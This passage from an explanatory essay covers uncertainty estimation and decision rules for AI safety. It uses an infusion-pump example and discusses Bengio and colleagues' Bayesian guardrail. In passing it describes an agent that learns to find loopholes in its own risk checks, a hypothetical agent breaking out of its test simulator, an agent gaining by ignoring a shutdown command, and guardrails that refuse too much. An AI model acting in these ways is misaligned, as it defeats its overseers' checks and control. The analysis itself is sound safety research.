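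They also trained image classifiers on between 1 and 100 per cent of the available pictures. Adding more pictures of the same kind doesn't change how ambiguous the pictures are, so the aleatoric estimate should not start high and fall as the training set grows. In three cases out of four, it did. A model trained on little data also estimates the randomness of outcomes poorly, so the lack of data affects both the aleatoric and the epistemic estimate.

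*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) was a larger test. It reimplemented 19 methods for estimating uncertainty and tested most of them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution that the entropy formula can split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. For all twelve, the two estimates ranked the photographs in similar orders, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 (1 means an identical order).

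Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the estimates from an ordinary classifier and those from Mahalanobis, which measures how far a photograph is from the training data. They therefore attribute the stronger correlations to the formulas rather than the photographs.

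The Mahalanobis method was best at detecting corrupted photographs, but it was also the only one whose designers had tuned it on that type and level of corruption. Its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one level more severe. This makes the result less encouraging for an agent in a hospital, which will meet unfamiliar patients whose differences nobody has described in advance.

Training can also affect how well a model separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) requires each estimate to follow the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure and not respond to the other kind. In one comparison, the epistemic estimate's correlation with the true aleatoric uncertainty was 0.985 for a pretrained model and 0.312 for a model trained from scratch.

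In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026) built 13 partly artificial datasets with known true probabilities to make such checks easier. They point out that the two kinds of uncertainty still have no universally accepted definition, so a method can do well under one definition and badly under another.

### Disagreement about the definitions

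Researchers disagree about what formulas for epistemic uncertainty should measure, so better formulas would not help. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show this with a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one certain that the answer is yes and the other certain that it is no (the bottom row of the table above). Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the possible models say it is at its maximum. Those who define it by the number of models still possible say it is close to its minimum, because only two are left. A third group defines it by distance from the training data, and would need to know where the data lie to judge how high it is.

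For the pump, the first two answers are both informative, and a single number called "epistemic uncertainty" can't express both. If a policy will injure either every patient of some kind or none of them, the hospital is very uncertain about what will happen to the next such patient, but it has very little left to learn, because one reliable observation would show which is true.

Researchers also disagree about what "aleatoric" means. Suppose the right dose follows a curve, but the designer's model can fit only straight lines. Some error will remain however many records she collects. Kirchhof and colleagues report that some researchers call this error aleatoric because more data can't remove it. Others disagree because a curved model could. A designer who adopts the first definition may accept an error that she could remove by changing the model.

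*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) argues that two categories are too few for everything researchers use them for. It proposes starting from a decision and its loss function, and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available choice, given the decision maker's current beliefs. The reducible part is the amount by which more data is expected to lower that loss. It depends on the loss function, on how the system learns and on which data the designer collects.

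We can apply this to policies A and B if the hospital chooses the one with the lower expected harm. Under the uniform prior, it picks A, with an expected harm of 1.10 units per treatment. If it could first learn B's true injury rate, it would switch to B whenever that rate was lower than A's estimated rate, and the expected harm would fall to 0.99 units. The reducible uncertainty about B is therefore about 0.11 units per treatment, measured in units of harm rather than bits. Under the other prior, the hospital initially picks B, but learning B's true rate would reduce expected harm by almost exactly the same amount.

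The calculation still depends on a list of possible outcomes and, in general, on the prior. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty will eventually disappear, and that this estimate can be very inaccurate when there are few data. They tested the estimate on problems simple enough to solve exactly, so the errors did not come from a faulty approximation. They warn that a model's own uncertainty is not a reliable sign that people can trust the model, and recommend checking its predictions against an outside source.

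Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, show what such a check would find. They derive the entropy formula from a quantity they call "subjective risk". "Risk" here means an expected loss, with no reference to harm. It measures how implausible the model's predictions are under the true distribution, and it splits into three parts:

$$\text{expected subjective risk} = \text{bias} + \text{epistemic} + \text{aleatoric}$$

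The last two terms are the familiar ones, and a designer can calculate them from the models alone. The bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth, so she can't calculate it without knowing the truth. Suppose two models both give a patient with kidney failure a 0.001 probability of injury, and the true probability is 0.2. The epistemic term is 0, because the models agree, and the aleatoric term is 0.011 bits. The bias is 0.31 bits, about 27 times the sum of the two terms she can calculate.

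*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies to earlier researchers who concluded from this bias that current methods are "fundamentally incomplete". It argues that a model can still be trustworthy locally if it meets a strict form of calibration, meaning its predicted uncertainty matches observed outcomes. This helps where the hospital has outcomes to compare with the predictions, but the hospital has none for patients with kidney failure.

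### Which data would reduce it?

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that more information could reduce. Young asks which information, and gives an example that fits policy C closely. Suppose the policy injures either every patient with kidney failure or none of them, with equal probability, and that all the test patients have healthy kidneys. The mutual information is 1 bit, so under the formula all the uncertainty about the next patient with kidney failure is epistemic. Testing another million patients with healthy kidneys would leave it at exactly 1 bit, while testing one patient with kidney failure would reduce it to 0.

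Young concludes that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the standard definition, if "reducible" means reducible by more data of the same kind. He proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that requires data from another source. In practice the difference is often a matter of degree. If one patient in 100,000 has a rare condition, the next 20,000 patients treated will probably include nobody who has it.

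This argument weakens the formula more than it weakens Varshney's definition, because knowledge that somebody could obtain "in principle" covers both of Young's parts. But to claim that it had reduced the uncertainty, a manufacturer would have to show that its tests included the patients it knew least about, not just that it had run more tests.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is harder to draw when an agent can ask questions. Differences caused by kidney function are aleatoric if the pump has only weight, age and blood pressure, but become reducible if it can request a blood test. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, points out more generally that measuring an extra feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, although people often call it irreducible.

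Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this happens constantly with agents based on language models. For example, a user may ask when the first Harry Potter film came out without saying in which country. The uncertainty looks irreducible if the agent must answer at once, but reducible if it can ask which country the user means. They recommend research on missing information, on follow-up questions and on explaining in words why an answer is uncertain. But Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) say in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most work on uncertainty in language models still uses single question-and-answer exchanges.

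### The case for keeping the distinction

Some researchers think the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is sound and the current mathematics is at fault. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a model to predict errors that more learning could remove, which are epistemic, and another to predict lasting ambiguity in the labels, which is aleatoric. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse.

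*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a similar separation. Its epistemic estimate was higher when the model made mistakes. Its aleatoric estimate was almost the same for correct and incorrect predictions, but rose with disagreement between the people who labelled the data.

These results show that a designer can estimate the two separately given separate evidence for each, but that evidence is not always available. In the second study, the aleatoric estimate followed human disagreement only where the data included labels from several people. For an infusion pump, several doctors could each recommend a dose for the same patient, but their disagreement would not show how differently two patients with the same readings respond to the same dose.

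A more practical defence of the distinction is that it helps people decide what to do. The source of uncertainty matters a great deal to someone who can wait and collect data, though *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a widely used introduction, accepts that it may not matter to someone who has to predict immediately. Even the flawed formula helps in choosing which data to collect. Bickford Smith and colleagues report that models learned faster when mutual information, rather than total entropy, determined which examples to label next. Kirchhof and colleagues also see value in the two terms for choosing training data, as long as authors define them precisely.

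Varshney's definition requires only this weaker version of the distinction. A designer can reduce her ignorance about patients with kidney failure without knowing its size in bits. On the present evidence, however, she can't conclude from an agent's low epistemic uncertainty score that little ignorance remains.

### Outcomes nobody listed

All three representations start from a list of possible outcomes. A posterior for policy B spreads probability over different rates of serious injury, and the models in an ensemble can predict different rates. But if nobody has thought of a particular drug interaction, the posterior omits it and no model in the ensemble predicts it. A set of distributions omits it too, because every distribution in the set covers the same list.

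*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this "ontological" uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the analyst has chosen the right variables, categories and type of model. It uses "epistemic" only for unknown quantities within that choice. Varshney's definition uses "epistemic" more broadly and includes the unlisted outcomes, so minimising only what the three representations can measure would satisfy only part of it.

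The same gap can affect the tests. Suppose engineers test an agent in a simulator and list every score it could get. If the agent broke out of the simulator and into another company's computers, it would cause a kind of harm that no score on the list represents.

The hospital could add "anything else" to the list, but it would need to estimate both the probability of an unforeseen event and how much harm it would do. It might set the probability at 1 in 10,000 per treatment, perhaps because nothing unforeseen happened in 10,000 tests. If the event is as bad as one serious injury, it adds 0.1 units to the risk. If it is a fault that injures 100 patients at once, it adds 10 units, which is ten times the whole risk of policy A. The test results give no reason to prefer either figure.

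The extra category does remind people that the list is incomplete, but they can also record their doubts in other ways. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that whoever approves an AI system should write down what they do not understand about it and whether that matters. They tried the wider method on two scenarios, one involving a fictional robotics company, but did not run the tests they had designed for the decision makers' own understanding. A written record can cover doubts that nobody knows how to quantify, such as a suspicion that the pump's designers consulted too few nurses. It can't include a danger that has not occurred to anyone, although a reader may think of one.

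## Decision rules that combine risk and uncertainty

Even if the hospital has no rate for trading risk against uncertainty, it can't choose a safe policy by minimising uncertainty alone. A policy that gives every patient a fatal dose has less epistemic uncertainty than policy A or policy B, because the hospital knows exactly what would happen to the next patient, but the policy is clearly unsafe.

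Hansson writes that reducing uncertainty is, strictly speaking, "an epistemic goal rather than a practical one". He argues that it still has practical benefits, because people who know more make better decisions and an option with little uncertainty keeps the risk within stricter bounds. Neither reason makes low uncertainty valuable in itself. The fatal policy, for example, keeps the risk within very strict bounds, but at the worst possible level. To weigh uncertainty against risk, the hospital needs a decision rule, a procedure for choosing an option based on what it knows about harms and their probabilities.

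### Four rules for one choice

Suppose the hospital opens a new ward and doesn't know whether its patients will clear the drug from their bodies at the usual speed or slowly. It can install policy A, install policy B or have a clinician set every dose. The expected cost of harm per treatment is:

| | Usual patients | Slow patients | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Policy B | 0.2 | 14 | 14 |
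| Clinician | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Minimax chooses the option with the lowest worst-case cost, so it picks the clinician. The choice depends only on the worst case. If policy B cost nothing with usual patients and 2.01 units with slow ones, minimax would still pick the clinician, whose worst-case cost is 0.01 units lower.

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available in the same state. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose this rule for machine learning, along with a version that uses ratios. They write *θ* for the unknown state, *R(h, θ)* for the risk of model *h* in that state and *R\*(θ)* for the risk of the best model if the state were known. The designer then minimises one of these:

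$$\max_\theta\,\big(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\theta\,\frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}$$

The difference resembles an engineer's safety margin, and the ratio resembles a safety factor. On the new ward, policy B is best with usual patients and the clinician is best with slow ones.

| | Regret, usual | Regret, slow | Largest regret | Ratio, usual | Ratio, slow | Largest ratio |
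|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Policy B | 0 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Clinician | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Both rules pick policy A. It is never the best option, but it is never far behind.

The ratio rule is fragile when costs are small. If policy B's cost with usual patients fell from 0.2 to 0.1, policy A's largest ratio would double to 10 and the rule would switch to B, even though B would be just as dangerous with slow patients as before. The rule also switches to B if the clinician is unavailable. Policy A then becomes the best option for slow patients, which reduces B's largest ratio to 14/3, or about 4.7, while A's stays at 5. The hospital's choice between A and B therefore depends on whether the clinician is available, even though it was never going to choose that option. Minimax regret can also depend on an option that isn't chosen,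 although here it picks A with or without the clinician.

Randomising can reduce the largest regret further. If the hospital randomly assigned nine in ten treatment decisions to policy A and the rest to the clinician, the largest expected regret would be 0.9 instead of 1. However, Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that it may be hard to explain to medical staff why a random number generator is choosing treatments.

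The fourth rule minimises expected cost, which requires a probability *p* that the patients are slow. The expected cost is then 1 + 2*p* for policy A, 0.2 + 13.8*p* for policy B and 2 for the clinician. Policy B has the lowest expected cost if *p* is below 0.8/11.8, or about 6.8 per cent. Policy A has the lowest between 6.8 and 50 per cent, and the clinician has the lowest above that.

We can also use these figures to quantify Hansson's first reason. If *p* is 5 per cent, the best choice is policy B, with an expected cost of 0.89 units. If the hospital could find out which kind of patients it had before choosing, it would use B for usual patients and the clinician for slow ones, and the expected cost would be 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.29 units. Finding out would therefore reduce the expected cost by 0.6 units per treatment, because the hospital would choose the clinician instead of B if its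 patients were slow.

A simpler rule adds a penalty for uncertainty to the expected cost, such as twice the gap between an option's highest and lowest costs. This can lead to absurd choices. For example, a policy might cost 0.5 units with usual patients and 1.9 with slow ones, and be better than the clinician in both cases. With *p* at 5 per cent, the policy's expected cost is 0.57 and its penalty is 2.8, for a total of 3.37, while the clinician's total is 2. The hospital would therefore choose the clinician, who does more harm with both kinds of patient, because the rule counts uncertainty as bad in itself.

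### Protecting against a set of distributions

Minimising expected cost requires a single probability for slow patients, while minimax uses no probabilities at all. Distributionally robust optimisation lies between them. The designer chooses an ambiguity set 𝒫 and minimises the expected loss under the least favourable distribution in it:

$$\min_{h}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_P[L(h)]$$

Suppose experience on similar wards suggests that *p* is somewhere between 2 and 20 per cent. The highest expected cost in that range is 1.4 units for policy A, 2.96 for policy B and 2 for the clinician, so the hospital picks A. If the range ended at 5 per cent, the hospital would pick B. If the range ran from 0 to 100 per cent, the rule would be the same as minimax.

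For a learned agent, designers usually build the set around the distribution of the training data and include every distribution within a chosen distance of it. CVaR, the average cost over the worst outcomes, is a special case of the highest expected cost over such a set. For the worst 1 per cent, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as under the original distribution. Policy A's probability of serious injury can then rise from 0.001 to 0.1, which gives an expected cost of 100 units, the same as its CVaR.

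The designer still has to choose how large the distance is and how to measure it. Some distances only allow changes in how often the recorded cases occur. Policy C's test patients all had healthy kidneys, so reweighting them cannot produce a patient with kidney failure. Other distances also allow cases that differ slightly from the recorded ones, which helps only if the dangerous patients are similar to those in the data.

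### Robust decisions over a whole treatment

During a treatment, a wrong estimate of one dose's effect will affect every later decision. An ordinary Markov decision process has a single probability *P(s′ | s, a)* of moving to state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*. A robust one has an ambiguity set of such probabilities, and the value of a policy is its worst expected total over that set, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) traces early work on the problem to 1973 and credits the more complete theory to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

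The usual solution relies on the Bellman equation. Let *v(s)* be the lowest expected total cost from state *s* onwards. It equals the cost of the best action now plus the discounted cost of whatever follows:

$$v(s)=\min_a\Big\{c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big\}$$

The robust version adds a maximum over the ambiguity set for that state and action:

$$v(s)=\min_a\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\Big\{c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big\}$$

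Grand-Clément treats this as a game in which the agent chooses an action and an opponent then chooses the probabilities least favourable to the agent. To solve the equation, a computer starts with any guess for *v*, calculates the right-hand side, and repeats with the result as the next guess. The discount factor shrinks the error each time, so the guesses approach the only solution.

Suppose a patient is either stable or has low blood pressure. An hour of low pressure costs 10 units, and staff always restore it by the next hour. In a stable patient, a strong dose costs nothing in itself but causes low pressure with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05. A weak dose costs 0.2 units in extra pain, and its probability is between 0.01 and 0.02. With a discount factor of 0.9, always giving a dose with cost *c* and probability *q* has a total cost, starting from a stable patient, of

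$$v=\frac{c+9q}{0.1+0.09q}$$

| | Middle of the range | Worst probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong dose | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Weak dose | 3.3 | 3.7 |

An agent that used the middle of each range would give strong doses, and a robust agent would give weak ones.

This calculation lets the opponent choose the worst probabilities for each state and action separately, an assumption called rectangularity. This assumption makes it possible to compute the best policy efficiently, according to *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). For general ambiguity sets, the problem is strongly NP-hard, so researchers don't expect to find an efficient method.

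However, rectangularity can make an agent too cautious. Suppose one decision in a treatment is dangerous only for patients who clear the drug slowly, and another only for patients who clear it quickly. If each danger causes 5 units of harm, no patient faces more than 5. A rectangular set allows both dangers in the same treatment, so the worst case becomes 10 units. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) makes this criticism and proposes making all the probabilities depend on a few shared factors, such as how quickly a patient clears the drug.

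### The worst part of a posterior

A hospital with a posterior distribution can be cautious without a separate ambiguity set by averaging over only the highest few injury rates that the posterior allows. This applies CVaR to the policy's possible injury rates rather than to individual treatments, so it measures how bad the policy could be on average.

For the original tests of policies A and B and the two priors used earlier, the expected harm per treatment is:

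| Prior | A, whole posterior | B, whole posterior | A, worst 5% | B, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 1.1 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 19.7 |
| Beta(0.1, 199.9) | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Over the worst 5 per cent, policy A looks better under both priors, because policy B's 200 tests do not rule out much higher injury rates. It is reasonable to treat the hospital's lack of knowledge about B as a reason not to install it in this way. Over the worst 20 per cent, however, the second prior gives 1.5 units for A and 1.2 for B, so B looks better again under that prior.

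### When someone chooses the inputs

The patients on a new ward may be harder to treat than expected, but nobody selected them in order to make the pump fail. An attacker does exactly that. If inputs arrive by chance, the risk is the average cost over all inputs *x*, weighted by their probabilities. If an attacker can choose the input, the cost is the highest he can find:

$$\sum_x P(x)\,c(x) \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad \max_x\, c(x)$$

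Suppose a policy gives the right dose for every combination of readings except one. That combination occurs by chance in one treatment in a million and always leads to a serious injury, counted as 1,000 units of harm, so the risk from accidents is 0.001 units per treatment. If an attacker discovers the combination and enters it as false readings in one treatment in 10,000, the average risk rises to about 0.1 units, a hundred times higher. More tests on ordinary patients would hardly help, because they would almost never include the combination.

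Pessimism is easier to justify here than on the new ward, because the attacker really is looking for the worst case. Designers use a limited version of minimax called adversarial training. They decide how far an attacker could change each input, find the most damaging change within that limit and train the model on the result:

$$\min_h\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

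Here *δ* is the change to the input and *Δ* is the set of changes the designer allows. If *Δ* contains changes of up to 5 units in a blood pressure reading, the training gives no assurance against an attacker who changes the patient's weight. The training also combines two kinds of rule, taking the average over patients and the maximum over attacks.

A learned agent can create the same problem for its own safety checks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how a designer could ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the program that estimates the risk of its actions. Suppose the program wrongly approves 1 in 100 dangerous doses. If the errors were independent, an agent that kept proposing different dangerous doses would get one approved within 300 attempts about 95 per cent of the time. Training that rewarded approved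 doses could be enough to produce this behaviour, even if the agent did not intend any harm.

### Is one prior enough?

Many Bayesians think that the robust rules solve a problem that does not exist. Their main authority is Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. Savage listed conditions that he thought any rational person's preferences should meet, and proved that someone who meets them acts as if she had a single probability *p(s)* for each state and a utility *u* for each outcome. As Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, write it, the value of an option *x* is

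$$\nu(x)=\sum_{s}p(s)\,u(x(s))$$

On this view, ignorance about the new ward is just another reason to choose a particular value of *p*. Bayesians can add that the robust rules contain a hidden prior. The clinician has the lowest expected cost only if *p* is at least 50 per cent, so a hospital that chooses the clinician by minimax acts as if slow patients were at least as likely as usual ones. It may have no reason to believe that. Choosing an option that is best under no prior would not solve the problem, because another option, or a random mixture of other options, always costs less in every state.

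In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described choices that do not fit Savage's conditions. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You win a prize if you bet correctly on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But if yellow also wins in both bets, most would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. No single prior explains both choices. The first implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the opposite, because adding the probability of yellow to both sides cannot change which is greater.

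A set of priors explains these choices as a preference for bets with known odds. The probability of red is exactly 1/3, while that of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The probability of black or yellow is exactly 2/3, while that of red or yellow could be as low as 1/3.

A Bayesian can reply that these choices are mistakes, and that the second can make people worse off by their own standards. Suppose you choose black or yellow, and the organiser announces whether the ball is yellow before paying out. If it is, you win with either bet. If it isn't, you face a choice between red and black, and you would switch to red because of your first preference. You end up with the bet on red or yellow that you rejected, so you might pay the organiser to keep quiet. Defenders of Ellsberg's choices answer that you can make a plan in advance and keep to it. This avoids the loss, but you have to ignore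 what you would prefer after the announcement.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects to the Bayesian ideal on different grounds, because it requires a definite probability for every statement about the world, which is far more than a human mind can handle. In practice, people treat most of their beliefs as certain and return to doubt when the stakes rise. For example, someone who has checked a revolver may say he knows it is empty, but he will still object if another person points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger.

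This is a stronger objection to Bayesianism as advice for people than as a design for machines, although exact Bayesian calculations are also too slow for most machines. Benavoli and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that a rough Bayesian calculation is better than none.

Hansson also denies that a rational person must minimise expected harm when the probabilities are known. In his example, gas is leaking in a factory, and the only available repairman has a 90 per cent chance of dying if he goes in. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas leads to 10, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. Someone who agrees could keep a single prior and assign a disutility to unfairness, so the example is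 less of a problem for Savage than for the usual practice of adding up deaths.

For the hospital, both approaches require judgement. A Bayesian has to decide whether *p* is nearer to 5 or 10 per cent, and someone who uses a robust rule has to decide where the range ends. The threshold may be the most useful result, because both can accept that policy B has the lowest expected cost only if *p* is below 6.8 per cent, and then look for evidence of whether it is.

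### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues combine a single prior with a cautious rule. They want a program, called a guardrail, that checks each action an agent proposes and rejects it if the probability of harm might be too high. The true theory of the world is unknown, but the program has a posterior over a list of theories, each of which gives a probability that the action will cause harm.

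Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, a correct minority may lose. If it always follows the most worried member, it will never underestimate the danger, but one member with an implausible theory can block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider only the worried members whose theories are plausible.

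Suppose three theories remain about what a certain dose will do:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |

The hospital rejects any dose with a probability of harm above 2 per cent. This dose's probability of harm, averaged over the posterior, is about 0.5 per cent, so an ordinary Bayesian program would approve it.

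The first guardrail finds the theory with the highest product and uses its probability of harm. Here that is theory 3, which gives a 20 per cent probability of harm, so the guardrail rejects the dose. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the probability selected this way will never be below the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which is not the case for an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns. It also doesn't give the number of observations needed.

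The second guardrail works even when the observations are not independent. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory only if its posterior probability is at least *α* times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. If *α* is 0.05, the guardrail drops theory 3 because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. The highest remaining probability of harm is theory 2's 1 per cent, so the guardrail approves the dose. If *α* is 0.01, theory 3 stays and the guardrail rejects the dose.

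The guarantee for this guardrail is

$$\text{if } \alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^*),\ \text{then}\quad P(\text{harm}\mid\tau^*)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\,\text{kept}}P(\text{harm}\mid\tau)$$

with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, at all times and for all actions. Here *τ\** is the true theory and *P(τ\*)* is its prior probability. If the three theories started with equal priors and the hospital wants 95 per cent confidence, *α* must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. Only the stricter guardrail meets this condition. A longer list of theories usually means a lower prior for each, which requires a smaller *α* and makes the guardrail more cautious.

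The guarantee also assumes that the true theory is on the list, so it does not cover a drug interaction that nobody has thought of. Harm is either present or absent in the proofs, so a hospital that cared about severity would need a separate limit for each level. And a computer has to calculate the posterior accurately, which Bengio and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

The experiment used a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Each action has ten known features, each 0 or 1, and its average reward depends on a hidden list of ten 0s and 1s. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible lists and learns from the rewards. If a single reward is above a certain level, the game "explodes" and the agent dies, so the actions with the highest rewards are the most dangerous. The experiment included 10,000 games for each guardrail, with at most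 25 turns per game.

The second guardrail's results depended strongly on *α*. With *α* close to 1, the guardrail rejected very little and the agent often died. With *α* close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the posterior, and was sometimes worse on both deaths and rewards. With 1,024 equally likely lists, 95 per cent confidence requires an *α* below about 0.00005, so the settings with a useful guarantee are at the cautious end. The first guardrail was also very cautious.

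Small risks add up over repeated actions. Even a guardrail with access to the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted actions with up to a 10 per cent chance of harm. An agent that took 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent chance of death, would have about a 93 per cent chance of dying.

### Options that cannot be compared

Benavoli and colleagues think the usual account of rational choice is too narrow for safe AI. They study an agent that helps a person whose preferences it must learn. It can act at once, do nothing or let the person decide. Suppose it thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to her, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting has an expected value of 0. If she knows what she wants, letting her decide has an expected value of 5, because she will accept the plan only if it is good. An agent that was certain about her preferences, and knew that she sometimes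 made mistakes, would expect no benefit from asking her. In 1,000 simulations, an agent that used only its best estimate of her preferences never let her decide.

Benavoli and colleagues also want to allow for incomplete preferences by letting people say that two options are incomparable. A person may value both pain relief and alertness and be unable to say which of two treatments is better overall. The methods companies use to train language models on human preferences generally require her to choose anyway. If her answers then differ from day to day, they look like mistakes, and an agent that models people as error-prone has less reason to consult them.

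This suggests another way to analyse the new ward. If *p* is between 2 and 20 per cent, policy A costs less than the clinician at every value in the range, so the hospital can rule out the clinician. Policy B costs less than A at some values and more at others, so the two are incomparable. This summarises the evidence accurately, but the hospital still has to choose between A and B.

The last step concerns harms that no amount of benefit should outweigh. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, so enough small amounts will always exceed any large one. By the hospital's scale, for example, more than 1,000 cases of discomfort are worse than a serious injury. Benavoli and colleagues apply the idea to an agent that should always obey a command to shut down. If obeying is worth 100 and each task is worth 1, an agent that could finish 101 more tasks by ignoring the command would gain from doing so.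 Giving obedience a higher finite value only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite value also fails, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 6, so the agent could no longer tell good tasks from bad ones.

Their solution is a lexicographic utility, under which the agent first compares options by whether they obey the command and considers the tasks only if there is a tie. They present this as a requirement for safe AI, but their argument holds only if the number of tasks is unlimited. For a pump that will perform at most 100,000 treatments, giving obedience a large finite value would have the same effect.

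The rule works less well when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues accept that an agent whose first priority was "do not kill" might refuse to drive a car, because every journey could kill someone. It would also refuse to run an infusion pump. If it ranked policies by their probability of death and used pain relief only to break ties, it would give up all pain relief to reduce that probability by one in a billion.

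The designer could treat all probabilities below one in a million as equal, but then she has to justify that threshold, and the rule becomes much like an ordinary limit on the probability of harm. Benavoli and colleagues consider a shutdown command easier because its meaning is fairly clear and engineers can prepare for the consequences. For example, an aircraft has a pilot who can take over when the autopilot stops, and a patient who depends on a drug would need a nurse nearby.

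### The cost of caution

A ban on every action that might harm someone would make ordinary life impossible. Hansson's example is driving through a town, which slightly increases the risk of death for everyone who lives there. A decision rule that does not penalise refusing will favour an agent that always refuses. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their unsolved problems, because some theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that an agent could learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, but they have not yet established a limit on how much useful activity a guardrail might prevent.

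On the new ward, the hospital can measure excessive caution in injuries. If all the harm consists of serious injuries, the expected number in 10,000 treatments is:

| | If *p* is 5% | If *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 11 | 14 |
| Policy B | 8.9 | 29.6 |
| Clinician | 20 | 20 |

Minimax picks the clinician whatever the value of *p*. If *p* is 5 per cent, this choice causes about 11 more injuries than policy B, even though the rule is meant to protect patients. Policy A causes only about 2 more injuries than B if *p* is 5 per cent, and about 16 fewer if it is 20 per cent. These figures leave out the patients elsewhere in the hospital whom the clinician could have treated instead of setting 10,000 doses.

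## What test data can guarantee

The comparison on the new ward assumed that the hospital knew how much harm each policy did to each kind of patient. In practice, it has a limited number of test results, and a dangerous policy can pass a short test by luck. Statistical guarantees limit how often this leads the hospital to accept a dangerous policy. Unlike the Bayesian estimates for policies A and B, they need no prior, but they depend on assumptions about how the test cases relate to later ones.

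### After 200 treatments without an injury

Policy B caused no serious injuries in 200 treatments. If its true injury rate is *p* and the treatments are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. With a rate of 1 per cent this is 13 per cent, so a clean record would not be surprising. With a rate of 3 per cent it is only 0.2 per cent. The hospital can therefore rule out rates that would make the record very unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5 per cent, the highest rate that it can't rule out after *n* clean treatments is

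$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this rate the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit, and the approximation at the end is the rule of three. For policy B, the exact limit is 1.49 per cent and the rule of three gives 1.5 per cent.

If there were *k* injuries, the limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer would occur 5 per cent of the time:

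$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

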